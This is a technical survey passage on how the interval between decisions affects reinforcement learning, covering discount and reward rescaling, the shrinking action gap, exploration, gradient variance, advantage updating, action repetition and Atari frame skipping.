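With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's horizon of about 100 decisions lasts 2 seconds at 50 decisions a second, but half a second at 200. A reward 2 seconds away keeps 37% of its weight at 50 decisions a second and 2% at 200. An agent learning to walk at the higher rate therefore almost ignores a fall that its current step will cause 2 seconds later.

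To keep the horizon at 2 seconds, four short decisions together have to shrink a reward as much as one long decision did:

    γ' · γ' · γ' · γ' = 0.99
    γ' = 0.99^(1/4) ≈ 0.9975

The new horizon is about 400 decisions, which is again 2 seconds. In general, the new discount factor is the old one raised to the power of (new interval / old interval).

Rewards also need to be adjusted for the interval between actions. CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step, so cutting the interval to a quarter makes the total reward for ten seconds of balancing four times as large. Tallec and colleagues treat the reward as a rate and multiply it by the interval, which keeps returns comparable. This works for rewards that build up over time, but not for one-time rewards, such as a bonus for reaching a goal. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) scales the reward at the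 end of an episode with the time step, so its policies score slightly higher in tests with larger steps.

These corrections are easy to make, but they may not be enough. Tallec and colleagues rescaled the discount factor in all their tests, and ordinary methods still got worse when the intervals between actions were short.

### Action values become too similar to rank

Many algorithms learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the expected return from taking action a in state s for one interval, and pick the action with the highest value. The *action gap* is the difference in expected return between the best action and another action in the same state. An action held for less time has less effect on the return, so the gap shrinks as the interval gets shorter.

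A few lines show how fast. Let δt be the decision interval in seconds, r the reward per second, γ the discount factor per second, and F(s, a) the rate at which the state changes under action a. V(s) is the value of the state under the policy, and V′(s) is the slope of that value. By definition,

    Q(s,a) = r(s,a)·δt + γ^δt · V(s')

where s' is the state one interval later. For a short interval,

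    s'     ≈ s + F(s,a)·δt
    V(s')  ≈ V(s) + V′(s)·F(s,a)·δt
    γ^δt   ≈ 1 + ln γ · δt

Putting these into the first line and dropping terms in δt² gives

    Q(s,a) ≈ V(s) + δt · [ r(s,a) + V′(s)·F(s,a) + ln γ · V(s) ]

The choice of action affects the action value Q(s, a) only through a term multiplied by δt, the time between actions. As δt goes to zero, Q(s, a) approaches the state value V(s) for every action, so Q can no longer be used to tell which action is better. Leemon Baird made this argument informally in 1994, and Tallec and colleagues proved it in 2019.

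The interval between actions never reaches zero on a computer, but a network's errors start to matter while it is still well above zero. Suppose a state is worth about 100, and holding the better of two actions earns 10 more points of return per second than holding the worse one. Suppose also that the network's estimate of each action value has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is 0.1% of the state's value.

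| Decision interval | Action gap | Wrong choices | Return lost per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.0 | almost none | almost 0 |
| 0.02 s | 0.2 | 8% | 0.8 |
| 0.005 s | 0.05 | 36% | 3.6 |
| 0.001 s | 0.01 | 47% | 4.7 |

At a timestep of 0.001 seconds, each wrong choice loses only 0.01 points, but the agent makes a thousand choices a second and gets nearly half of them wrong, which is about as bad as choosing at random. Real networks probably do better than this table shows, because their errors tend to be in the same direction for all the actions in a state, and a shared error doesn't change how the actions rank.

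The derivation also assumes that value changes smoothly with the state, which isn't always true. For example, a pendulum that has to swing up can do so directly from some starting states, but must rock back and forth first from others. The value jumps at the border between these two sets of states, so one brief action there can still make a large difference.

### Random actions cancel out

To discover better behaviour, an agent has to try actions its policy wouldn't choose. The simplest way is to pick a new random action at each decision. When decisions are close together, random pushes to the left and right mostly cancel out, and the agent hardly moves.

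Park, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods*, illustrate this with a random walk, and a version of their example is easy to work out. An agent moves left or right at 1 m/s for 2 seconds and earns a reward only if it finishes at least 1 m from the start. If it picks a direction at random every δt seconds, it makes 2/δt moves of length δt, and its final position has a typical spread of

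    δt · √(2/δt) = √(2·δt)

At an interval of 0.1 seconds, the spread is 0.45 m and the agent earns the reward in about 4% of episodes. At 0.02 seconds, it earns the reward about once in two million episodes. At 0.001 seconds, the spread is 0.045 m and the chance of reaching the reward is below one in 10^100. Tuning the rest of the algorithm would not help, because the agent would never see a reward to learn from.

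Agents with a few discrete actions often explore with ε-greedy, which follows the policy most of the time and takes a random action with a small probability ε. Tallec and colleagues proved that this scheme also stops exploring as the interval between actions shrinks, because the motion approaches a fixed blend of the policy's motion and the average random motion. If ε is 0.1 and random pushes to the left and right balance out, the agent behaves as if it always followed its policy with a motor 10% weaker.

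The remedy is random variation that lasts a set number of seconds. Tallec and colleagues use an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random quantity z that drifts about and keeps returning toward zero:

    z ← z − κ·z·δt + σ·√δt·(a standard normal random number)

The variation persists for about 1/κ seconds, whatever the interval between decisions. In the example above, a random velocity that is typically 1 m/s and persists for half a second would spread the agent by about 1.2 m at both 10 and 1,000 decisions a second. Discrete actions have no push to add z to, so the method runs a separate random process for each action, adds its value to that action's estimated merit, and chooses the action with the highest total.

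### Gradients get noisier

Policy-gradient methods can learn without ranking actions by Q. The policy outputs an action, random noise shifts it slightly, and the algorithm makes the shifts that preceded high returns more likely. A popular example is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which collects a batch of decisions with the current policy, uses the batch to update the policy, and then discards it.

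These methods have trouble with short intervals as well, as Munos (2006), in *Policy Gradient in Continuous Time*, first showed. Consider the simplest possible change to a policy, shifting all its actions by the same amount. From one episode of N decisions, the basic method estimates the effect of this change on the return as

    return × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N) / σ

where σ is the size of the random variation and each ε is one decision's variation in units of σ. The sum of N independent variations has a variance of N. If luck in the environment gives the return a variance of at least c, whatever the agent does, then that luck multiplies the sum, and for an episode of T seconds

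    variance of the estimate ≥ N·c/σ² = T·c/(δt·σ²)

Park and colleagues proved this bound for any environment with that much inherent randomness. The true effect of shifting all the actions stays about the same at short intervals, but the estimate of it is noisier.

A 10-second episode has 500 decisions at an interval of 0.02 seconds and 10,000 at 0.001 seconds, which makes the bound 20 times as high. At the shorter interval, a batch with a fixed number of decisions also contains a twentieth as many episodes. Together, these effects make the variance of the batch's average about 400 times as high.

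Practical algorithms reduce the noise, for instance by subtracting an estimate of the expected return. But when Park and colleagues measured the variance on eight simulated control tasks, it rose at short intervals for both PPO and the basic method. PPO still struggled at the shortest intervals even after they reduced its learning rate in proportion. They suspect that poor exploration caused the remaining trouble.

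Learning a value function has a similar problem. Most algorithms improve their estimate of V(s) by comparing it with the next reward plus the estimated value of the next state, a method called temporal-difference learning. Cheng, Guo and Zhang (2025), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State*, analysed what happens when random disturbances constantly affect the agent. The predictable part of the change in value shrinks in proportion to the interval between actions, but the random part shrinks more slowly, in proportion to the square root of the interval.

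Suppose the value changes predictably by 1 per second and randomly by about 1 over a second. If the agent acts every 0.02 seconds, the predictable change between actions is 0.02 and the random change is about 0.14, seven times as large. If it acts every 0.005 seconds, the changes are 0.005 and about 0.07, so the random change is 14 times as large. The algorithm then needs four times as many samples to estimate the trend equally well. Cheng and colleagues proved that the variance of the one-step update, when scaled so that its predictable part doesn't vanish as the interval shrinks, grows as one over the interval.

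### Advantage updating

Baird's 1994 remedy for the collapse of action values was to learn the bracket in the formula for Q directly. This quantity, the *advantage rate*, is the gain per second from taking an action instead of following the policy:

    A(s,a) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / δt

In the example with two actions, the advantage rates differ by 10 at every interval, even when the action values differ by only 0.01. Tallec and colleagues turned the idea into a method for deep networks, Deep Advantage Updating. One network learns V and another learns A, and for each stored transition the algorithm does the following:

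```
target = r * dt + gamma**dt * V(s_next)
error  = (V(s) + dt * A(s, a) - target) / dt

change V's weights by -(alpha_V * dt) * error * gradient of V(s)
change A's weights by -(alpha_A * dt) * error * gradient of A(s, a)
```

Different pairs of V and A could still produce the same Q, since adding something to V and subtracting the matching amount from A leaves Q unchanged. To prevent this, the method computes A as the advantage network's output for the given action minus its output for the action the policy would choose, so the policy's own action always has an advantage of zero.

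The learning rates contain a factor of δt because an agent that acts more often also updates more often. If it makes four times as many updates per second, each update has to be a quarter as large for the networks to learn the same amount per second. Tallec and colleagues proved that no other power of δt works as δt approaches zero. If the learning rates shrink more slowly than δt, the weights can grow without bound in an arbitrarily short time. If the learning rates shrink faster, the weights stay at their starting values.

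The experiments compared this method with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which learns Q for continuous actions such as motor forces and trains a policy network to maximise it. The learning curves plot performance against seconds of experience, averaged over five runs. The new method was quite robust to changes in the interval between actions on Pendulum, BipedalWalker and Ant, a four-legged walker. DDPG got worse at short intervals on Ant and Half-Cheetah, and on Pendulum it became more erratic as training went on. DDPG used the corrected discount factor, so a short horizon can't explain these failures. When its rewards and learning rates were rescaled too, DDPG did slightly worse.

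The results on the other tasks were less encouraging. CartPole's were too noisy to interpret, and on Half-Cheetah the new method's performance wasn't clearly independent of the interval. Tallec and colleagues suggest this is because the robot can settle into several poor habits, such as moving along on its head or its back, and the value jumps at the borders between them.

Some parts of the algorithm also still depended on the number of decisions rather than the time elapsed. The memory of past transitions had the same number of entries at every interval. A memory of a million transitions covers about five and a half hours at 50 decisions a second but less than an hour and a half at 200. The optimiser, RMSProp, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. In a noisy environment, that size depends on the interval, so the learning rate should shrink with the square root of δt.

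Advantage updating also does not solve the noise problem. The algorithm divides the error by δt, which magnifies random changes in value along with the signal. Cheng and colleagues found that the method learned more slowly when intervals were short and strong random forces acted on the simulated robots. Its gradients were also noisier, relative to their size, than those of a multi-step alternative.

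### Repeating an action until the state changes

Another approach is to keep the simulator's timestep short but have the policy make fewer decisions. The policy could choose both an action and how many seconds to hold it. Holding an action keeps exploration moving in one direction and reduces the number of random terms in the gradient, but the agent can't react to anything that happens during the hold.

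Park and colleagues designed safe action repetition to avoid this. The policy outputs an action and a distance, and the agent repeats the action until its state is further than that distance from the state in which it chose the action. The distance between two states is the average change across all the numbers in the state, after scaling each to a comparable range. A push from outside changes the state quickly, so the agent makes a new decision at once.

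The paper on safe action repetition compares it with policies that choose how long to hold each action, using the example of an alarm that goes off at a random moment and must be switched off within x seconds. A policy that chooses durations can never hold an action for longer than x seconds, because the alarm might go off just after it commits. It therefore makes at least 1/x decisions per second while waiting, and the noise in its gradient grows with the number of decisions. With safe action repetition, two decisions are enough, one at the start and one when the alarm goes off.

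On an inverted pendulum, the trained policy repeated its actions over a wider range of states when the pendulum moved slowly than when it moved fast. Park and colleagues then raised the frequency of random pushes from 2.5% to 20% of decisions. Policies that chose how long to repeat an action learned shorter durations as the pushes became more frequent, while the distances used in safe action repetition didn't need to shrink.

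Park and colleagues tested PPO and other algorithms with and without safe action repetition, at intervals down to 0.002 seconds for Half-Cheetah (normally 0.05) and 0.0005 for Hopper (normally 0.008). Without it, the algorithms' performance dropped at short intervals. With it, performance was mostly stable and often best at the shortest interval, though it declined slightly in a few tasks such as Swimmer. Safe action repetition also outperformed advantage updating in most tasks, while making about 17.6 times fewer decisions on average at the shortest intervals. The two methods used different base algorithms, PPO and DDPG, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the repetition.

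The physics step must also have changed in some of these experiments, because Half-Cheetah's usual step of 0.01 seconds is too long for an agent that decides every 0.002 seconds. The results therefore partly reflect finer physics. This matters more when comparing one method across decision intervals than when comparing two methods at the same interval.

Safe action repetition also needs a sensible measure of distance between states. Averaging differences works for joint angles and speeds but can fail for camera images, because two images can differ in most of their pixels and still show nearly the same situation.

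### Scaling the settings of PPO and SAC

Most practitioners would rather adjust a standard algorithm's settings than replace it. Farrahi and Mahmood (2023), in *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, worked out how to do this for PPO and for Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which learns action values from stored experience and rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. Their main task was Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. They fixed the physics step at 2 milliseconds and varied only the interval between the agent's decisions, testing 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 milliseconds. Episodes lasted 2.4 seconds.

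PPO with its usual settings learned well when the agent acted every 16 milliseconds but failed at 4 milliseconds, where its return stayed near zero. PPO updates the policy after every 2,000 decisions. At 16 milliseconds, that batch covers 32 seconds, or about 13 episodes. At 4 milliseconds, it covers 8 seconds, or just over three episodes. At 64 milliseconds, PPO learned slowly, probably because 128 seconds of simulated time passed between updates.

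Farrahi and Mahmood then searched for the best settings at each interval. Converting their results to seconds reveals a regular pattern.

| Decision interval | Best PPO batch | Batch in seconds | Best SAC discount | SAC horizon in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 8,000 | 32 | 0.961 | 0.10 |
| 8 ms | 8,000 | 64 | 0.923 | 0.10 |
| 16 ms | 4,000 | 64 | 0.851 | 0.11 |
| 32 ms | 2,000 | 64 | 0.851 | 0.21 |
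| 64 ms | 1,000 | 64 | 0.851 | 0.43 |

The best batch size covered 64 seconds of experience at every interval except the shortest, and that exception may exist only because the largest batch tested was 8,000 decisions. PPO also splits each batch into mini-batches for its individual updates. The best mini-batch size covered about 0.2 seconds of experience at intervals of 4, 8 and 16 milliseconds. At the two longer intervals, the best mini-batch was the smallest tested, at 12 decisions. These results suggest that the number of decisions in a batch or mini-batch should be inversely proportional to the interval.

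Farrahi and Mahmood first rescaled PPO's discount factor as the theory recommends, along with λ, which controls how far PPO relies on observed rewards instead of its own value estimates. At 4 and 8 milliseconds, this lowered performance for almost every batch size, and they suspect gradient noise was the cause. With the usual discount factor of 0.99 and λ of 0.95, PPO evaluates each action mainly by the next 17 or so decisions. After rescaling for 4 milliseconds, it uses about 66, which adds more random variation to the estimate.

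A second explanation, based on the SAC results, is that the rescaling rule was correct but was applied to a bad starting value. At 16 milliseconds, SAC's best discount factor on Reacher was 0.851, a horizon of about 0.1 seconds, while the standard 0.99 gives 1.6 seconds. Rescaling 0.99 for an interval of 4 milliseconds keeps the horizon at 1.6 seconds, far too long for this task. Leaving it at 0.99 shortens the horizon to 0.4 seconds, which is wrong in theory but closer to the best value. From 4 to 16 milliseconds, the best discount factors in the table follow the rule almost exactly, but neighbouring candidates in the search differed about twofold in horizon, so this is only a rough check.

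In a second task, balancing a double pendulum for up to 16 seconds, the mismatch was in the opposite direction. The best discount factor at 16 milliseconds was 0.9987, a horizon of about 12 seconds. Keeping the discount factor at 0.99 at 4 or 8 milliseconds clearly reduced SAC's performance. Tuning it at 16 milliseconds restored the lost performance, and rescaling the tuned value added little.

On Reacher, the best discount stayed at 0.851 at intervals above 16 milliseconds. The rescaling rule would have lowered it to 0.52 at 64 milliseconds, a horizon of about two decisions. An agent may need to look a few decisions ahead however long each one lasts. But the rule helped on a real robot arm when the interval went from 40 to 120 milliseconds. At 120 milliseconds, SAC did poorly with a discount of 0.99 and somewhat better with 0.92, the value that suited 40 milliseconds. With the rescaled value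 of 0.79, it did almost as well as it had at 40 milliseconds.

For PPO, Farrahi and Mahmood settled on a compromise:

    batch and mini-batch:  old size × (old interval / new interval)
    γ and λ:               rescale for longer intervals, keep for shorter ones

With this rule, PPO learned at every interval in both simulated tasks and did better on Reacher than with the usual settings. On the real arm, a batch of 400 decisions worked well at an interval of 40 milliseconds but significantly worse at 10, and raising the batch to 1,600 restored the performance. Starting with a batch of 2,000 and a mini-batch of 50, PPO did about equally well at both intervals, so a large batch can hide the problem.

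The rule still requires tuning the settings at one interval first. For SAC, the discount factor most needed this tuning, because no single default suited both Reacher and the double pendulum.

### Newer algorithms

Since 2025, several researchers have designed algorithms for continuous time instead of fixing ones that measure time in decisions. Most of these algorithms learn the advantage rate. *A Continuous-Time Actor-Critic Framework for Jump-Diffusion Controls with Normalizing Flows* (2026), for instance, extends the advantage rate to systems that change both gradually and in sudden jumps.

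The method of Cheng and colleagues reduces noise by adding up the rewards over a window of several steps and comparing the values of the states at its two ends, rather than the values of two neighbouring states. If the window has a fixed length in seconds, the predictable change inside it does not vanish as the interval between actions shrinks, and Cheng and colleagues proved that the variance stays bounded. The method also subtracts each action's estimated advantage rate from the sum, so the algorithm can learn from data collected by earlier policies.

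The tests used Pendulum, Half-Cheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with random forces added to the simulation. DDPG and SAC did reasonably well with the standard settings but got substantially worse as the time step shrank and the forces grew. Giving DDPG a window of several steps helped somewhat, but it still learned slowly. The new method did best in most of the tests, and its lead grew under the harder conditions. These experiments don't test the theorem directly, because the window was a random 2 to 10 steps long instead of a fixed number of seconds. A test on a simpler control problem came closer to doing so. In that test, an earlier advantage-rate method learned faster at a time step of 0.001 seconds but deteriorated at 0.00001 seconds, where the new method with a window of 100 steps held up better.

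Nguyen (2026), in *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow*, deals with intervals that vary within an episode. Ordinary Q-learning sets a state's value to that of its best action, but at very short intervals this is almost the value it already had, so learning stalls. Nguyen's algorithm moves the value in the direction of the best advantage rate, by a step size that doesn't depend on the interval:

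    new V(s) = V(s) + τ · (highest advantage rate in s)

This is the simplest version. The main algorithm, a relative of SAC, replaces the maximum with a soft average that gives more weight to good actions. In tests on simulated robots, the time between decisions varied at random. For Half-Cheetah, it ranged from about 0.2 to 3 times the normal interval. Over 12 runs per task, the method outperformed SAC, PPO and two other standard algorithms. It also outperformed earlier continuous-time methods, which did worse than the standard algorithms even though they should have handled irregular intervals better. Nguyen attributes this to their training objectives, which combine the value and the advantage rate in a single problem that is hard to optimise.

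Continuous-time theory also has a gap when the policy is random. It usually replaces the random actions with their average effect, which is exact only if the agent makes decisions infinitely often. *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a real agent deviates from this average by an amount that depends on how often it draws a new action. Cheng and colleagues avoid the issue by learning a deterministic policy and adding noise only to explore. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* instead accounts for how the system moves between time steps when it computes the gradient. This brought large improvements over a discrete-time algorithm, even for a version that was otherwise nearly equivalent to that algorithm.

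## Why does frame skipping often improve learning?

A larger frame skip often raises the return a learning algorithm reaches, even though it can't raise the best return a game allows. Nearly all the experiments below train a new policy for each frame skip.

### How Atari agents came to act on every fourth frame

Frame skipping began as a way to save computing time. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns action values from screen images, and trained it on seven Atari 2600 games, which run at 60 frames a second. The agent saw the screen and chose an action only on every fourth frame, and the emulator repeated that action in between. Emulating a frame takes far less computation than running the network, so the agent could play roughly four times as many games in the same time.

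Space Invaders was the exception. The researchers used a skip of 3 because the game's lasers blink, and with a skip of 4 they were invisible in every frame the agent saw. Current software usually avoids the problem by merging the last two frames before each decision.

There was nothing special about a skip of 4. Earlier work on the same games used 5, as Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, and 4 later became the usual default. Castro trained DQN on five Atari games and found that the choice of skip still has a large effect on scores. The skip also changes what the agent sees. Atari agents usually receive their last four observations together so that they can detect motion. With a skip of 4 these observations span a fifth of a second, but with a skip of 30 they would span a second and a half, and a fast ball would seem to jump around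 the screen.

### The best frame skip differs by game and by learner

In *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015) tested whether longer skips also help learning. They trained agents on six games with skips of 0, 20, 60 and 180. They count only the repeated frames, so at 0 the agent makes a decision on every frame. They trained the agents by neuroevolution, which improves networks by keeping and varying the ones that score well.

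| Game | Best of the four skips | Approximate time between decisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0 | 1/60 s | 34 |
| Pong | 0 | 1/60 s | 15 |
| Q*bert | 20 | 1/3 s | 3,380 |
| Beam Rider | 60 | 1 s | 1,663 |
| Space Invaders | 60 | 1 s | 1,912 |
| Seaquest | 180 | 3 s | 2,258 |

Each score is the highest that any network reached in a single episode, averaged over five runs, so one lucky game can raise it. But luck can't explain the Breakout result, where agents with a skip of 180 always scored zero.

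Breakout requires finer control than Seaquest. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that shoots enemies and must surface before its air runs out. Useful manoeuvres can last for seconds, such as a long climb to the surface or steady fire at a row of enemies. In Breakout, the paddle has to be under the ball when it comes down. If the paddle is 16 pixels wide and moves 2 pixels per frame, a skip of 4 lets it stop every 8 pixels, so it can always cover the landing point if it has time to get there. With a skip of 30, it can stop only every 60 pixels and covers about a quarter of the places where the ball might land.

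Sygnowski and Michalewski (2016), in *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, call large frame skips, such as 30, disastrous in Breakout. They based this on the results of Braylan and colleagues and didn't train with a skip of 30 themselves, but their own scores were already lower with a skip of 8. They used DQN's learning method with networks that read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen.

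| Game and network | Skip 4 | Skip 8 | Skip 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, small | 100 | 83 | – |
| Breakout, large | 178 | 103 | – |
| Seaquest, small | 1,360 | 2,064 | 2,093 |
| Seaquest, large | 2,680 | 2,284 | 2,044 |

In Seaquest, longer skips helped the small network and hurt the large one. This pattern is only suggestive because it compares the best scores from noisy training runs. *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network* (Lakshminarayanan, Sharma and Ravindran, 2016) provides stronger evidence that the best skip for Seaquest depends on the algorithm and network. Its DQN scored 5,450 with a skip of 4 and only 1,707 with a skip of 20, whereas the evolved networks had done best with a skip of 180.

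### The price of inertia

*An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) explains these results as a trade-off. Repeating actions makes the best possible policy worse, but it reduces the harm from the learner's mistakes.

Suppose the agent repeats every action d times. It then faces an ordinary decision problem, which they call the induced problem, with these parts:

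    reward      =  r₀ + γ·r₁ + … + γ^(d−1)·r_(d−1)
    next state  =  the state d steps later
    discount    =  γ^d

With γ = 0.99 and d = 4, the new discount factor is 0.961. The horizon shrinks from 100 decisions to about 25, but it covers the same amount of game time.

The cost of repetition depends on how much harm one unwanted repeat can do. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a once in state s and then acting perfectly, with a free choice on every step. Let Q*(s, aa) be the return from taking a twice and then acting perfectly. The *price of inertia*, Δ, is the largest difference between them:

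    Δ = maximum over all s and a of  [ Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, aa) ]

The loss from repeating an action, Δ, is small if the agent can easily undo a wrong step. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues show that when every action is deterministic and reversible, Δ is at most four times the largest single-step reward, however long the task lasts. Δ can be enormous if one extra step sends a robot off a ledge.

Repeating an action d times adds d − 1 repeats, and each costs at most Δ, discounted by how late it comes. For one decision, the loss is therefore at most

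    Δ · (1 + γ + … + γ^(d−2))

which is 2.97Δ for γ = 0.99 and d = 4. The agent may lose this much at every decision. Later decisions count for less, by a factor of 0.961 each time, so their weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.961), or about 25.4. The product of 2.97 and 25.4 is about 75, so a skip of 4 lowers the best possible return by at most 75Δ. In general,

    loss from repetition  ≤  Δ · (1 − γ^(d−1)) / ((1 − γ)·(1 − γ^d))

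The benefit comes from the learner's errors. Suppose every learned action value is within ε of the true one. If the agent overrates a bad action by ε and underrates the best one by ε, it can choose an action that is 2ε worse. Such mistakes can recur at every later decision, and the total loss is at most

    loss from errors  ≤  2ε · γ^d / (1 − γ^d)

The fraction is 99 without skipping and about 24 with a skip of 4.

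| Frame skip | Maximum loss from repetition | Multiplier on 2ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99 |
| 2 | 50Δ | 49 |
| 4 | 75Δ | 24 |
| 8 | 88Δ | 12 |
| 32 | 97Δ | 2.6 |

If the value errors are equally large at both settings, the combined bound is 198ε without skipping and about 75Δ + 49ε with a skip of 4. The bound with skipping is smaller when Δ is less than about 2ε, meaning that one unwanted repeat does less harm than a mistake caused by the value errors. This fits the Atari results fairly well. A weak learner has large errors, so it can gain from a long skip even in a game where the skip would hurt a better learner. In Breakout, Δ is large because an unwanted repeat just before the ball lands can lose the agent a life.

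However, the bounds don't identify the best skip. With the same ε at every setting, the combined bound keeps falling as the skip grows if Δ is below about 2ε, and keeps rising if Δ is above that. Yet Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues expect intermediate skips to do best, and their experiments support this. The likely reason is that the bound assumes the maximum loss for every repeat, while in many tasks the first few repeats cause almost no loss and later ones cause a lot. They constructed a problem where the loss exactly equals the repetition bound, but they expect it to be far smaller in most tasks.

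### A grid with pits, a pendulum and a football defence

A small artificial task tests the trade-off directly. An agent walks through a grid of cells to a goal, losing 1 point per step and more if it lands in a pit. It moves in the chosen direction 85% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Varying the pit penalty gives prices of inertia of about 2, 10 and 55.

Exact calculation showed that longer skips lower the best possible return at all three prices. A Q-learning agent then faced a harder version of the task, in which randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring cells had to share their values, much as a neural network may fail to distinguish similar states. After 6,000 episodes, the best policies came from skips above 1. Since the grid was the same in both cases, the advantage of skipping came from the learning process.

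The double pendulum Acrobot, with its usual step of 0.2 seconds, is a more realistic test. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues trained agents on it with Sarsa, an algorithm that learns action values from the actions the agent takes. They tuned the algorithm's other settings for a skip of 1, which should have favoured acting at every step. But a skip of 3, which holds each push for 0.6 seconds, gave the best policy after 8,000 episodes, and skips of 2, 4 and 5 also beat a skip of 1.

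A skip of 3 was also best for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and the noise in its gradient fell as the skip increased. Making fewer decisions would reduce the noise if each decision adds a random term, but this is not a full explanation, because repeating an action also makes the reward for each decision larger.

The largest effect appeared in a simulated football game played on half a pitch. Two attackers faced a goalkeeper and one learning defender, which could mark a player, reduce the angle to the goal, go to the ball or defend the goal. The defender received a reward of 1 if the attackers failed to score. Episodes averaged about 100 steps, so with a skip of 1 the algorithm had to work out which of about 100 decisions had affected the result.

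With a skip of 1, Sarsa did only slightly better than choosing at random, but with a skip of 32 it outperformed a defender from Helios, which won the RoboCup simulation league in 2010 and 2012. At that skip, the learning defender made only three or four decisions in a typical episode. Longer skips also improved exploration a little. A defender choosing at random prevented a goal in 10% of episodes with a skip of 1 and in 15% with a skip of 128.

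The type of action probably helped. "Go to the ball" is a whole behaviour, and a defender that repeats it can keep adjusting its path as the ball moves. Holding a motor at a fixed force for 32 steps would leave the agent with much less control, so the result isn't evidence for using such a long skip with a robot's joints.

### Why a lower discount factor is not equivalent

If a shorter horizon helps, one could instead lower the discount factor and let the agent act on every step. With a discount factor of 0.961, the agent would look about 25 decisions ahead, the same as with 0.99 and a skip of 4. But those 25 decisions would cover only a quarter as much game time, so lowering the discount factor can reverse which outcome the agent prefers.

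Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 10 after 200 steps.

| Setting | Value of 1 now | Value of 10 later | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, skip 1 | 1 | 10 × 0.99²⁰⁰ = 1.34 | wait |
| γ = 0.99, skip 4 | 1 | 10 × 0.961⁵⁰ = 1.34 | wait |
| γ = 0.961, skip 1 | 1 | 10 × 0.961²⁰⁰ = 0.003 | take 1 now |

The skip preserves the original preference because the later reward is discounted over only 50 decisions. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues prove the general version of this, that evaluating a fixed policy at every d-th step gives the same values as evaluating it at every step. Lowering the discount factor also doesn't make exploratory actions last long enough to have an effect.

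On Acrobot, lowering the discount factor from 1 to 0.99 cut the time to finish from about 107 steps to 96. A skip of 5 with no discounting did better, and a skip of 3 with a discount factor of 0.999 did best. In the grid with pits, lowering the discount factor didn't help.

### What the policy learns

A policy learns timing that suits the frame skip it was trained with. With a skip of 4 on an Atari game, it can start or stop an action only 15 times a second. If something happens between decisions, the policy can't respond until the next one, a delay of up to 67 milliseconds and half that on average. With a skip of 60, the delay can reach a second.

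This delay also affects which route is best. In the grid with pits, the best policies for skips of 1 and 3 differ mostly near the pits. An agent that chooses a direction at every step can safely take two steps toward a pit three cells away and then turn. With a skip of 3, choosing to move toward the pit is likely to take the agent into it, so the agent has to turn earlier or go another way.

Slower reactions are sometimes an advantage. Agents that act on every frame can learn strategies that depend on faster-than-human reflexes, and Braylan and colleagues cite earlier examples from Bowling, Kung Fu Master, Video Pinball and Beam Rider. A longer skip rules out these strategies but not other ways of exploiting a game, and it can make some of those easier to find.

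*For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers, 2026) shows this in Street Fighter II. The researchers used PPO to train agents to play Ryu against the game's own scripted Ryu. After training, agents with a skip of 4 won 74% of 100 games, and agents with a skip of 8 won 89%. Agents with skips of 16 and 60 won every game, even though a skip of 60 allows only one decision a second. One agent that the researchers examined closely kept repeating the same few moves, which the scripted opponent couldn't handle. A long skip makes this kind of strategy easier to discover because a single decision produces a long run of the same move.

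Two other differences may have contributed to these win rates. The discount factor was 0.94 per decision, apparently at every skip, which gives a horizon of about 1 second at a skip of 4 and 17 seconds at a skip of 60. All agents trained for 10 million steps. If a step means one decision, the agent with a skip of 60 trained on 15 times as much fighting as the one with a skip of 4.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested the trained policies, without further training, against 11 characters they had not faced before. The agents with fixed skips mostly lost, whether the skip was short or long. Averaged over the characters, the win rate was 14% for a skip of 4 and 10% for a skip of 60. An agent whose skip varied at random between 4 and 16 during training won 33% of its games. Varying the timing may have discouraged strategies that work against only one opponent, though the figures are rough because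 there were only 20 games per opponent.

### Agents that choose how long to repeat

The most useful interval can change within a game. In Seaquest, an agent can hold "up" for seconds while it surfaces, but must change direction quickly when enemies attack from several depths. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore gave DQN two versions of every action, one lasting 4 frames and one lasting 20. This doubled the number of outputs but left the learning method almost unchanged.

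| Game | Fixed skip of 4 | Choice of 4 or 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 5,450 | 10,458 |
| Space Invaders | 1,189 | 2,796 |
| Alien | 2,085 | 3,114 |

The trained agents chose the longer version for 70 to 79% of their decisions. Each agent in the comparison made the same number of decisions, so if the proportions were similar during training, the flexible agent played nearly four times as much Seaquest as the agent with a skip of 4. Extra play alone can't explain its higher score, though, because the agent with a fixed skip of 20 played even more and scored far lower than either.

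Adding a separate output for every combination of action and duration soon becomes unwieldy. With Atari's 18 joystick actions and ten possible durations, a network would need 180 outputs. Sharma, Lakshminarayanan and Ravindran (2017), in *Learning to Repeat*, avoid this with a method called FiGAR, which needs only 18 + 10 outputs because it chooses the two separately:

```
action   = sample from action_policy(state)
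duration = sample from duration_policy(state)

repeat the action for that duration, collecting discounted rewards
advantage = return achieved - return expected

if advantage is positive: make both choices more likely
if advantage is negative: make both choices less likely
```

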